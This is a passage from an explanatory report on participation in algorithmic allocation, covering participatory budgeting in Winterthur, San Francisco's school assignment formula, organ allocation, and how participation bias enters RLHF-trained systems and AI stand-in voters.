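Of the 32 members who answered a survey afterwards, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their chances to take part. Several had not understood the algorithm. One of them found it "good to know that somehow everything was taken into account". Ten said the algorithm had influenced their votes, and one had dropped every project that the groups already strongly supported. Equal Shares rewards leaving out such projects, but this had a limited effect in Winterthur because members were still much more likely to vote for projects with broad group support.

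Everyone surveyed had helped make the decisions. The committee rejected 78 of the 121 applications, and the study did not collect those applicants' views. One of its two authors works for the foundation and the other helped design the process, so an independent survey of the rejected applicants would be especially valuable.

### A fixed formula that parents call a lottery

Since 2011, San Francisco has assigned children to elementary schools using a fixed formula, a variant of Top Trading Cycles, with no machine learning. Families rank as many schools as they like. Each child points to her favourite school that still has room, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. If Ana wants the school where Ben has priority, and Ben wants the school where Ana has it, they trade priorities and each gets the school they want. The procedure then removes the children it has placed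 and repeats. Siblings of current pupils have the highest priority, followed by children from areas with the lowest test scores, and a random draw is used only to break ties. No family can get a better place by misreporting its preferences.

The city's school board hoped its formula for assigning students to schools would be transparent and reduce segregation. To find out why it had fallen short of these hopes, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analysed 4,594 applications from 2017. None of the parents felt they clearly understood the formula. One said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." Another had heard from some parents that it was best to list many schools and from others that listing only two would improve the odds. All 12 households that reported their education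 level included someone with a degree, so parents with less schooling may well have found the formula even harder to understand.

The priority for disadvantaged areas worked as designed, in that 96% of children from those areas got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. But they enrolled in schools where 45% of third-graders met the English standard, compared with 57% at the schools other children attended. Families can only choose schools they know about and can reach. One parent without a car described being offered a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs.

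Families unhappy with their assigned school could enter further rounds, but some got the same school each time with no explanation. Parents online recommended going to the enrolment office repeatedly or staying on a waiting list until ten days into the school year, both of which take time that many parents do not have.

In December 2018, the board found that segregation had increased and voted to replace the system. Two years later it adopted a plan that would have limited families to schools in their zone. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) quotes a study by researchers who helped design that plan. In their simulations, zones with reserved places made minority pupils less concentrated in high-poverty schools but reduced choice. Citywide choice with reserved places and priority by distance could cut segregation further, but families would find it harder to predict which school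 their children would attend. No policy was best on every measure, so the board still had to decide which goal mattered most.

The zones never took effect. The school district postponed them and kept citywide choice for 2026–27 (SFUSD, *April 2025 Update*, 2025). In October 2026, the board voted for a different replacement, a guaranteed place near home. According to SFUSD (2026), the final vote will be in April 2027 and the new system will start in 2028–29. By then, the district will have kept using the old formula for almost ten years after the board decided to drop it.

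### Livers and lungs

Organ allocation systems can be hard to classify as fixed or learned, because a fixed formula can contain weights estimated from data. Das gives the example of MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease that services use to put the sickest first. In 2018, the UK began ranking many adults who need a liver by a transplant benefit score instead. Statisticians fitted the score's weights to the records of past patients, and the formula does not learn as it runs. The score is the difference between how long a patient is estimated to live during the next five years with the liver on offer and without it. Das warns that such comparisons are least reliable for kinds of patients who seldom received the treatment in the past.

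The five-year limit also contains a value judgement. Suppose a 25-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 40 years with one, and a 60-year-old would live six months without and eight years with. The younger patient would gain 37 years and the older patient seven and a half. But because the score stops counting at five years, the younger patient's counted gain is two years and the older patient's is four and a half, so the older patient comes first. Better data would not change this result, so a patient who objected to it would have to challenge the rule itself.

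The United States switched to a system called continuous distribution for allocating lungs in 2023. The old rules sorted candidates into classes, partly by distance, so a patient just outside a boundary could rank below everyone inside it. The new system adds up points for urgency, expected survival, difficulty of finding a match, access for groups such as children, and the efficiency of getting the organ to the patient. The national transplant network asked patients, professionals and the public to compare these goals in pairs while it was designing the system. A committee used the answers as advice when it set the weights. Hospitals can ask a review board for an exception on a patient's behalf. Within the first year, the network changed the points for blood group after candidates with type O began receiving fewer transplants.

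### Voice, reasons, appeal and power

The table compares the three cases for which there are detailed studies.

| | Pittsburgh | Winterthur | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice before the rule was set | Staff, recipients, drivers and donors, but not clients | Residents drawn by lot, but not applicants | Families had a say on replacements |
| Reasons given to individuals | Dispatchers see why an organisation ranks high | Members get receipts | Some parents got none |
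| A way to contest a decision | Dispatchers can overrule the algorithm | No appeal described for applicants | Further rounds and waiting lists |
| Power to change the rule | The charity | The committee sets aims and weights | The school board |

In Pittsburgh and Winterthur, the people with the most say were not the ones who stood to lose most. San Francisco gave families the clearest way to seek a different result, yet the parents in the study had little trust in the system. A further round uses the same formula, so a family whose priority and preferences have not changed can only hope that a place has opened up. This helps families who were unlucky, but not a parent who thinks the district has misjudged her child's needs. An exception for a lung patient comes closer to an appeal, because a person considers facts that the score may have missed.

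Virtual democracy makes appeals harder in a different way. A pantry that loses a donation can learn that most of the 23 models ranked another pantry higher, but each may have done so for a different reason. The pantry could point out that the charity has its poverty rate wrong, but it could hardly argue with the weights, which are averages of private judgements by people it has never met. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people join or update their models at any time, which would at least give the pantry a vote in future decisions.

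The US network corrected its lung formula within months, while San Francisco has kept its rejected school assignment formula for years. Technology explains little of the difference, since both formulas are fixed and open to inspection. The network could change the points for blood group without changing the formula's purpose, but San Francisco had to decide among diversity, choice and schools close to home.

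### Why these cases cannot settle what works

People accepted rules they had helped to make in Pittsburgh and Winterthur and resented rules imposed on them in San Francisco, but participation may not explain the difference. The people who built the Pittsburgh and Winterthur systems also evaluated them, with volunteers who had given up days of their time. Outside researchers studied San Francisco's system after the board had voted to abandon it. The stakes also differed, since a pantry that misses one carload of bread may get the next, while a child may spend six years at her assigned school.

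None of the three studies included a similar group that was subject to a similar rule but had no part in making it. A food charity with branches in several cities could provide this comparison by giving every branch the same algorithm and inviting participation at only half of them. Without such a comparison, the cases are most useful for finding problems that a theorem or survey would miss, such as a priority that families without a car cannot use.

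### Consultation without power

Participation can also make a decision look better supported than it is. *WeBuildAI* describes an indirect form in which an organisation collects people's views but keeps full control of the design, and notes that telling people about it can "cultivate trust and increase the chances of adoption". An organisation could get these benefits without changing anything in response, which is MacCoun's worry about token courtesy. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don’t Like Any Of The Choices?*, add that collecting preferences is too narrow a form of participation. A parent who ranks ten schools, for example, cannot say that her local school needs more money. The paper also uses school assignment to argue that satisfying individual preferences may hold back social justice.

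Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports that the San Francisco school district surveyed nearly 3,000 people before the board's latest vote. Of these, 72% said that Option B, which offers a neighbourhood place with the right to apply elsewhere, would meet their needs. Only 48% said the same of Option C, which limits applications elsewhere to special programmes. The board chose Option C by five votes to two.

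The board has a reasonable defence. The percentages add up to more than 100, so some people could accept either option, and the survey was not a binding vote. Members who backed Option C argued that open choice rewards families with the time to learn how to use the system to their advantage, and those families may also be the most likely to answer surveys. If so, always following the majority of respondents would give them still more influence. But parents at the meeting warned that limiting choice could hurt poorer families and those in the city's south-east, whom the board said it wanted to help.

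The survey did not win the board much approval either. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) describes considerable opposition from parents across the district. Because the survey figures were public, anyone could see that the board had gone against them and ask why. Organisers can more easily use a consultation to disguise a decision already made if they keep the responses private.

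A more general reply is that people who live with a problem know things that designers do not. Meg Young, who studies how to make AI accountable to the public, argues that their input directs technology towards problems people actually have rather than ones chosen for them. Staff at the charity in Pittsburgh had assumed that drivers cared most about short trips, but some drivers' models gave equal weight to recipients' needs. "I think you end up hearing from the people who care," said one employee, who began to doubt her own emphasis on travel time.

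People with this kind of knowledge are worth consulting even if they have no vote, as long as the plan can still change. An organiser can show that it can by saying beforehand which parts are open and explaining afterwards what changed and why. San Francisco's district has promised to meet families in their schools and neighbourhoods before the final vote in April 2027. The attendance boundaries, the tie-breakers and the money for neglected schools are still undecided, so families who come could have considerable influence, even if the board will not reconsider Option B.

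## Whether systems trained on approval inherit participation bias

San Francisco's school board could go against its survey because people made the final decision. If a district instead trained a system on the answers, the people who responded would shape every decision the system made. Developers fit an approval-trained system to people's votes, ratings or choices so that its outputs win more approval. DeepMind's Democratic AI, which learned from paid online players, is an example. Participation bias arises when the people who give feedback differ from the whole group affected by the system. The mathematics of training shows how this bias enters a system, but nearly all measurements of its size come from chatbots.

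### From choices to a reward model

Chatbot developers commonly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People known as raters compare two outputs for the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores outputs, so that the outputs raters tend to choose get higher scores.
3. They adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

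The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Koster and colleagues used a formula of the same form for their virtual players' votes.

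Nothing in the formula identifies the rater. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work out what this means when raters come from groups with different preferences. Suppose group u supplies a share η(u) of the feedback, and its members prefer a to b with probability P_u. The reward model then fits the average

P(a over b) = Σ η(u) · P_u(a over b)

A group's weight is its share of the feedback, whatever its share of the population, so turnout affects the average. The average does no harm if the raters represent the population the system is meant to serve. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) explicitly make this assumption in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

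Collecting more feedback from the same mix of people makes the average more precise but does not move it towards the population's view.

### A town where the correction fails

Suppose a town of 1,000 people wants a system to choose between two allocation rules, A and B. Group X has 400 members, who all favour A, and 30% of them give feedback. Group Y has 600 members, but only 10% of them give feedback, all in favour of B. The system receives 120 choices for A and 60 for B, so it picks A.

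Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than B's. The third step of training can turn this modest lead into near certainty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in the ideal case, training multiplies an output's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the output's score and β sets how hard developers push for high scores. If the system starts equally likely to recommend either rule, it recommends A two-thirds of the time when β is 1 and 97% of the time when β is 5.

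A statistician would normally correct for unequal turnout by dividing each group's count by its participation rate. That gives 120/0.3 = 400 for A and 60/0.1 = 600 for B, so the system picks B.

But suppose that half of Y's 540 silent members favour A.

| | For A | For B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback as received | 120 | 60 | A |
| Weighted by participation rate | 400 | 600 | B |
| What all 1,000 people want | 670 | 330 | A |

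The weighting correction made the estimate less accurate. Support for A was 66.7% in the raw feedback, almost exactly the true 67%, but 40% after weighting. The raw figure was right only by luck. If all of Y's silent members had favoured B, the weighted figure would have been exact.

Weighting by group assumes that, within each group, people who give feedback want the same things on average as people who don't. That was false in Y, where the raters were unanimous and the other members were evenly split. Nobody could have discovered this from the feedback. Group membership predicted every choice in the data, so weighting by group would have looked well justified. In this town, the correction picks the wrong rule if more than 100 of the 540 silent members (about 19%) favour A, which someone could learn only by asking them.

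### When there are more than two options

The reward model ranks options by Borda count, the rule that the Pittsburgh food charity's algorithm used to combine its models' rankings. An option's Borda score here is the share of raters who prefer it to another option, averaged over the other options. With two options and one view per rater, this is the same as ranking by majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the Borda result for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

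Suppose some raters rank three allocation rules A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A.

| Raters who rank A first | A's score | B's score | C's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 20% | B |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5% | A |

In the first row, most raters put A first, but B wins because everyone prefers B to C. If that row describes the whole town, but people who favour A give feedback at twice the rate of the others, they make up 75% of the raters. A then wins, even though the town's opinions have not changed.

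Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, which critics say rewards blandness. They also report that many developers first replace the raters' choices on each pair of outputs with the majority's choice, treating disagreement as noise. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the first row of the table, A beats both rivals by 60% to 40%, so it wins under the Copeland rule. Replacing individual choices with the majority's can therefore change the winner even if the raters stay the same.

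The theorem applies to an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each output any score. Real reward models also have to score outputs that nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model can score one output below another even when every rater prefers the first, so a real system may not follow the Borda count exactly.

Comparisons also record which option people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students. Training on customer feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

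### Who rates language models

There is little public evidence about raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes them as paid workers, often hired through crowdwork platforms or contractors. It cites a 2023 study by Santy and colleagues, which found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. That finding covers language datasets in general, so it may not describe the people large AI companies now pay to rate chatbots.

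One public dataset, PRISM, links people's ratings of chatbot answers to details such as their age, education and religion. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) say in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that such detail is rare in public preference data. Outsiders therefore cannot compare most systems' raters with the population.

Researchers can compare finished models with opinion polls. Before 2025, they mostly did this by putting survey questions to language models. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, built a test from Pew Research Center polls in 2023. Yang (2025) writes in *Reward Model Perspectives* that this work found consistent social and political leanings, but that models often refuse to answer or change their answers when the wording of a question changes.

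Yang avoided this problem by testing seven open reward models directly. Each model scored the possible answers to 493 of the Pew questions, and Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups tended to fall in a similar order from best to worst matched, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting them to take a particular group's perspective did not remove the gaps.

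This is not the result one would expect if raters' views passed straight into reward models and the raters were mostly young graduates. The raters may not have been mostly young graduates, or the language models on which developers build reward models may have already been biased. The method might also favour whichever group is most divided, because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score produces nearly equal percentages, which resemble that group's answers. The study shows that reward models fit some groups better than others, but Yang did not vary the raters, so it does not show that the mix of raters is the cause.

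Some feedback may not express a preference, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled view, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. An inconsistent rater may be careless or have good reasons to find the question hard. Developers who filter out inconsistent raters are also deciding who takes part, and if inconsistency is more common in one group, the filter will reduce that group's influence.

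Other biases may affect all groups of raters alike. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that raters' habits, such as judging an answer by its opening words, can easily pass into the final model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. They have not yet measured this, but if they are right, even a representative group of raters could produce biased feedback.

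### Tests of reweighting

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) borrow a standard correction from opinion polling. They divide each group's share of the population by its share of the raters, then copy the feedback of under-represented groups until the proportions match. They test this on 3,000 tweets with simulated raters. In the simulation, half of the population is more likely to call a tweet offensive but supplies only three of the nine ratings for each tweet.

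Models trained on the skewed ratings misjudged how many people would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two halves disagreed more. Copying the missing half's ratings reduced the error to about what a balanced set of raters would have produced. The results for hate speech, which was rare in the data, were unclear except on ambiguous tweets. For offensive language, the skew hardly affected how well the models predicted yes-or-no labels, so a developer who checked only accuracy could have missed the bias.

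In the simulation, each half's raters were drawn at random from that half, which guaranteed the assumption that failed in the town. Eckman and colleagues warn that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used for the weights are related to people's judgements. Meeting this condition was not enough in the town, where group membership was closely related to the raters' judgements and the weights still gave the wrong answer.

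Sana and colleagues tested corrections on real people, the 1,394 PRISM raters. They used a lottery designed for citizens' assemblies, which draws panels that match the US population on seven characteristics while giving everyone as fair a chance of selection as possible. They trained one model only on the choices of a 145-person panel, a second on everyone's choices weighted by each person's chance of selection, and a third on everyone's choices unweighted.

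An AI judge, GPT-5.2, then compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions, using 75 principles drawn from proposals and votes by a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults. The panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons. The weighted model beat the unweighted model in only 52.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%.

This difference is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that weighting everyone by their chance of selection amounts, on average, to training on panels drawn by the lottery. If representativeness explained the panel's success, the weighted model should have done about as well. The researchers drew only one panel for the main test, so the result may be due to chance. The panel also supplied about a tenth as much data, which its model saw many more times during training. When the researchers shortened the training to allow for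 this, the panel's model still came first, though its lead over the model trained on another small, demographically balanced group of raters shrank slightly.

Even the gain of two percentage points may not come from demographics. The weighted model first gave every rater equal influence, whereas in the unweighted model people who had made more comparisons counted for more. Correcting that imbalance could have helped by itself. The panel matched US proportions for characteristics such as age and religion, but only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US group. The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change a chatbot's behaviour, but it gives only weak evidence that demographic weights bring that behaviour closer to the public's views.

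### Separate models and other voting rules

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that no single reward model can represent groups that want different things. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, and varied the ratio between the groups. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
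|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy at predicting the minority's choices had occurred by the time they made up a third of the raters, which is Y's share of the feedback in the town. Accuracy below 50% is worse than chance.

Their alternative sorts raters into groups by the choices they make, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the system to do its best for whichever group is worst off. In one test, its answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. Training with a single reward model, fitted to a 10 to 1 mix of the two groups, gave 55.1% and 45.1%. But the new method appears to have had equal numbers of raters from both groups. A single reward model fitted to equal numbers reached 56.0% and 52.0%, so much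 of the second group's improvement came from balancing the raters.

In the town, this method would stop X from gaining influence through higher turnout, because a group's size would no longer matter. That is also a weakness for choosing a public rule, since a group of ten people would count as much as a group of 600. Y's reward model would still be based on 60 people who happened to agree, and a group that gave no feedback would have no reward model.

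*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each group of people who share a view influence in proportion to the group's size, estimated from the comparisons. Like the Method of Equal Shares, this approach protects minorities among participants but leaves out people who don't take part.

Halpern and colleagues describe another approach, Nash learning, which does not use scores. It looks for a system whose outputs do as well as possible with raters when compared with the strongest rival's. Under certain assumptions, no other rule that uses the same anonymous comparisons can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of welfare. But because the comparisons come only from people who took part, a better voting rule can treat the 180 people in the town who gave feedback more fairly without recovering the views of the other 820.

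Raters may also misreport their preferences to influence the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under an existing method for combining diverse preferences, a single rater who does this can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group. But with k raters, a rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. The researchers propose a compromise based on the median of the raters' estimated preferences, which nearly removes the incentive to misreport under extra assumptions.

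Turnout weights would make manipulation more tempting. If the town kept its weights fixed, a campaign for rule A would gain three times as much from recruiting a new supporter in Y as in X, because each of Y's raters stands for ten people.

### From chatbots to shared resources

The averaging formula and the Borda theorem apply to any system that developers fit to pairwise choices in this way, whether it writes text or divides food. The measured gaps, however, may differ for systems that allocate resources. Someone paid to compare two chatbot answers has little to gain from the result, while a resident who compares two housing rules may gain or lose a home. Self-interest could make the people who give feedback less representative, but higher stakes could also draw in people who would ignore a survey about chatbots. It is therefore reasonable to infer, but not established, that an approval-trained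 allocator would favour groups with high turnout.

A system for predicting votes on budget proposals comes closer to a direct case. Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2026) present it in *Privacy-Aware Predictions in Participatory Budgeting*, and designed it to help cities screen proposals before the vote. It uses the results of an earlier vote to predict how many votes a proposal will get, based on the proposal's description, cost, category and district. They used Toulouse's 2022 vote to predict its 2024 vote, and Wrocław's 2016 vote to predict its 2017 vote.

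The study compared conventional statistical models with two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, and scored their rankings of projects with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. The best score was 0.36 in Toulouse, from a statistical model that used word frequencies, and 0.51 in Wrocław, from Llama with similar past projects in its prompt. If there are no ties, these models put two projects in the right order about 68% and 76% of the time, respectively.

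That is useful, but not accurate enough to decide what reaches the ballot. If Toulouse had kept only the 30% of projects that the better language-model method ranked highest, it would have kept about half of the 30% that actually got the most votes. Wrocław would have kept about two-thirds. A random choice would keep 30% of them on average. The test was also easier than the real task in one respect, because every project in it had already passed the cities' screening, while raw submissions include many duplicates and unworkable ideas.

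### How a prediction could repeat past turnout

Zambrano and colleagues trained their Toulouse models on the choices of 4,532 voters in a city of about half a million people. If few people in one district voted that year and its projects did badly as a result, the models would learn to predict few votes for similar projects from that district. If officials then used the models' ranking to decide which proposals to estimate costs for first, the district's ideas might not reach the next ballot. Its residents would have even less reason to vote, and their absence would affect the next round's training data. The study did not test for this cycle, but each step is plausible.

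Screening out proposals with little support saves everyone time if they would lose anyway, but that is harder to assume when different people vote each year. In Toulouse, the number of voters rose by 60% between the two votes, to 7,260. A shortlist based on the 2022 vote could have removed the projects that new voters came to support. Better predictions would not solve this problem, because a system that perfectly predicted the 2022 electorate's choices would also reproduce its gaps in participation.

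The system uses no personal data about voters, which Zambrano and colleagues consider essential for public trust, but this makes participation bias harder to find. Users of the models cannot see which groups voted or adjust for those that did not, even though the models' data include each project's district, which can be a proxy for income or ethnicity. A city could protect privacy and still check for bias by having its statistics office compare turnout across groups and publish only the totals.

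Zambrano and colleagues recommend the system only as a first ranking for people to review, and warn that relying on it too heavily could make projects less diverse. They also point out that existing shortlists often come from committees with vague criteria, so a documented algorithm might be easier to challenge. A city could also put a few randomly chosen low-ranked proposals on the ballot every year. Their results would show which kinds of project the system underrates, which is evidence that past votes cannot provide.

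None of these studies follows participation bias from turnout, through training, to who gets a resource. Sana and colleagues changed the mix of raters but measured chatbot answers. Zambrano and colleagues used real budget votes but did not examine who had cast them. Their Wrocław data could support a first test, because the original ballots included some demographic information, which the team removed so that the two cities' data would match. A researcher could delete half of one group's ballots from the 2016 vote, retrain the models, and count how many of that group's favourite projects from 2017 dropped off the shortlist.

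## Simulations in which AI votes for absent citizens

Reweighting cannot recover the views of people who gave no feedback, so some researchers have tried to predict those views person by person. They use a stand-in voter, an AI model that casts a predicted vote for a person who did not vote. They give the model the list of projects, the voting instructions, and a profile of the person (such as her age, district and survey answers) or a record of how she voted before. The model returns a completed ballot, which the researchers count with the real ones.

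Researchers mostly check the predictions against the ballots of people who did vote, sometimes treating some of them as absent. One test is whether the predicted ballot matches the person's own. Another is whether a count that includes predicted ballots picks the same winners. If Ann votes for a park and Ben for a bridge, and the model predicts the reverse, both predictions are wrong but the totals are exactly right. That would be good enough for a poll, but Ann and Ben might object because each was supposed to have a vote.

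### Early stand-ins in Zurich

In an early test, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used the ballots of the 180 Zurich students who voted on 24 projects in 2023. Two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, each filled in 180 ballots for the same projects.

The models' ballots were too alike. When they could approve any number of projects, the students approved from two to all 24, with a median of ten. GPT-4's median was five, and its ballots varied much less. Without information about individual students, it heavily favoured cycling projects. Reversing the order of the project list reshuffled LLaMA-2's overall ranking, although the model gave a plausible explanation for each ballot.

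The researchers then added each student's district and stated interests to the prompt. When students and models had to pick exactly five projects, this raised the average overlap between GPT-4's choices and the student's from roughly one and a half projects to just over two. Random picks would overlap by about one. But the profiles also made GPT-4 vote too self-interestedly. The students gave nearly half their votes to their own district and a similar share to their favourite kind of project, while GPT-4 gave more to both. Yang and colleagues suggest that real voters also consider what the rest of the city needs, which a list of personal interests leaves out.

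### Aarau's voters and American voters

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026), in *Generative AI voting*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with more than 50,000 AI personas in 363 elections. They used six language models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3, and a conventional neural network for comparison. They collected the language models' choices in 2023 and 2025.

The 363 elections are combinations of models, profiles, ballot formats and counting rules, applied to five sets of human choices: three US presidential elections, Aarau's budget vote, and a question in the survey before that vote.

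| | People | Options | Simulated elections | Average match with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections, 2012 to 2020 | About 17,000 | 2 | 21 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey question | 3,314 | 5 | 207 | 28.0% |
| Aarau's budget vote | 505 | 33 | 135 | 5.7% |

Most of the personas represent Americans choosing between two candidates, and their profiles could include ideology and party. The Aarau profiles contained up to nine personal characteristics, as well as the person's political views, the kinds of project they wanted, who they wanted those projects to benefit, and what they expected of a good result.

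The researchers measured the match by taking every pair of options in which the person preferred one to the other and checking whether the AI ballot showed the same preference. A ballot that picked three of Aarau's 33 projects at random would match, on average, 8.5% of the preferences of a voter who had also picked three (3/33 × 30/32). The stand-ins' 5.7% therefore looks no better than guessing. The comparison is rough because the 5.7% average may include ballots reduced to a single choice, for which guessing would match only 3%.

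Under Equal Shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, the match between the winners chosen by AI ballots and by human ballots averaged 69.9%. This was 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

### Why results under Equal Shares were steadier

Some errors cancel out under any rule, as they did for Ann and Ben. Equal Shares also leaves more room for error than the greedy rule, because a cheap project needs few supporters. Aarau's budget came to about 29 francs per voter, so 35 people could pay for a 1,000-franc project if they spent their shares on nothing else. If 150 people want it, the project may still win even when stand-ins get most of their votes wrong. Under the greedy rule, a project near the cut-off can lose by falling a few votes behind a rival. When Majumdar and colleagues removed 80% of Aarau's voters, 84% of the winners under Equal Shares stayed the same.

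Equal Shares' advantage comes partly from its longer list of winners. If 17 of 33 projects win, a random list of 17 would match the true result by about 26% on the researchers' measure. With seven winners, as under the greedy rule, a random list of seven would match by 17%. The researchers adjusted for this by counting only as many of the most popular Equal Shares winners as the greedy rule selected. The match was still 22.8% higher than under the greedy rule. But in their tests of low turnout, the same adjustment removed much of Equal Shares' lead, and they advise caution in comparing the two rules.

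Results can also be steady without being representative. A rule that always funded the cheapest projects would give steady results whatever people wanted. Since the individual Aarau predictions were so poor, project costs may explain much of the agreement between the two lists of winners. But weak signals can add up over 505 voters, so the stand-ins may have contributed something. Counting random ballots under each rule would show how much of the 69.9% could be reached without AI.

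### Replacing the voters most likely to stay away

For the test closest to real abstention, Majumdar and colleagues used survey answers from 252 Aarau voters to identify those with low political engagement, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions. They removed varying numbers of these people from the count, then replaced between a quarter and all of them with stand-ins. They measured how much of the damage the stand-ins repaired:

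recovery = (match with stand-ins − match without them) / (1 − match without them)

If removing voters lowers the match with the original result from 1 to 0.6, and adding stand-ins raises it to 0.8, the stand-ins recover half of the loss.

Replacing 94 of the 126 people with low engagement repaired up to 50% more of the damage under Equal Shares than replacing people chosen at random. The advantage was about 40% when replacing people with weak digital skills and 25% when replacing distrustful people. These gains were small in absolute terms, averaging 0.71 additional corrected projects under Equal Shares and 0.47 under the greedy rule. The voting rule also mattered less here, since recovery was only 7.5% higher under the proportional rules than under the greedy one.

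All 252 people had voted and completed the city's questionnaires. Leaving their answers about projects out of their profiles lowered the match by 18.1%, more than any other omission. A city has no such answers from residents who neither vote nor answer surveys, so the test probably overstates how well stand-ins would represent them.

### When errors all point the same way

Errors cancel only if they point in different directions. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) tested whether they do by using a newer commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how Americans voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They included 10,912 respondents who had voted for a major party and whose profiles listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. They then compared the predicted Democratic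 share in each demographic group with the share its members reported.

In 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, and Claude's predicted Democratic share was only 3.1 points off overall. But it underestimated the share among men by 10.6 points and overestimated it among women by 3.5. It erred in the same directions in all three elections, making the predicted gap between men and women about three times its real size. It also underestimated the Democratic share among people with at most a high school education by 4.7 to 10.8 points.

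A model can predict most individual votes correctly and still make errors this large in a group's vote share. Suppose 50 of 100 men voted Democratic and 50 voted Republican. A model that mistakes 13 of the Democrats for Republicans and two of the Republicans for Democrats is 85% accurate, but it puts the Democratic share at 39% instead of 50%.

Taking the majority of five answers did not help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of the people. Leaving information out sometimes helped. The table shows Claude's largest error in 2020 among the groups defined by each characteristic.

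| Left out of the profile | Largest error with it | Largest error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Education | 10.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Race | 12.4 points | 18.5 points |

Claude appears to have given too much weight to gender and education. The rest of the profile could not make up for leaving out race, and without it the predicted Democratic share among Black voters was 18.5 points below the actual share. None of these omissions noticeably changed individual accuracy, so a city that checked only individual accuracy would not know which profile to use.

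A fairness instruction increased Claude's largest racial error in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points. The researchers had told Claude to avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. The 25.8-point error was for Native Americans, and the sample included only 89 of them, but the largest racial error also more than doubled in 2012. The instruction is based on the assumption that members of a community vote alike.

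Qi and colleagues see their result as complementing the Aarau study, because counting votes cancels out random mistakes but not systematic ones. On budget ballots, which they did not test, systematic errors could be harmful under Equal Shares, because AI stand-ins for an absent group would spend its members' share of the budget on projects the model wrongly associates with them.

### Stand-ins that learn from earlier choices

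Using a resident's own record avoids some of the stereotyping. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies a small group that votes repeatedly under rules designed to give everyone a turn at winning. Absence can distort such rules. For example, one rule raises a voter's weight after each round in which she does not get what she wants. If the count treats an absent voter as approving nothing, her weight grows every time she misses a vote, and she returns with more influence than those who took part.

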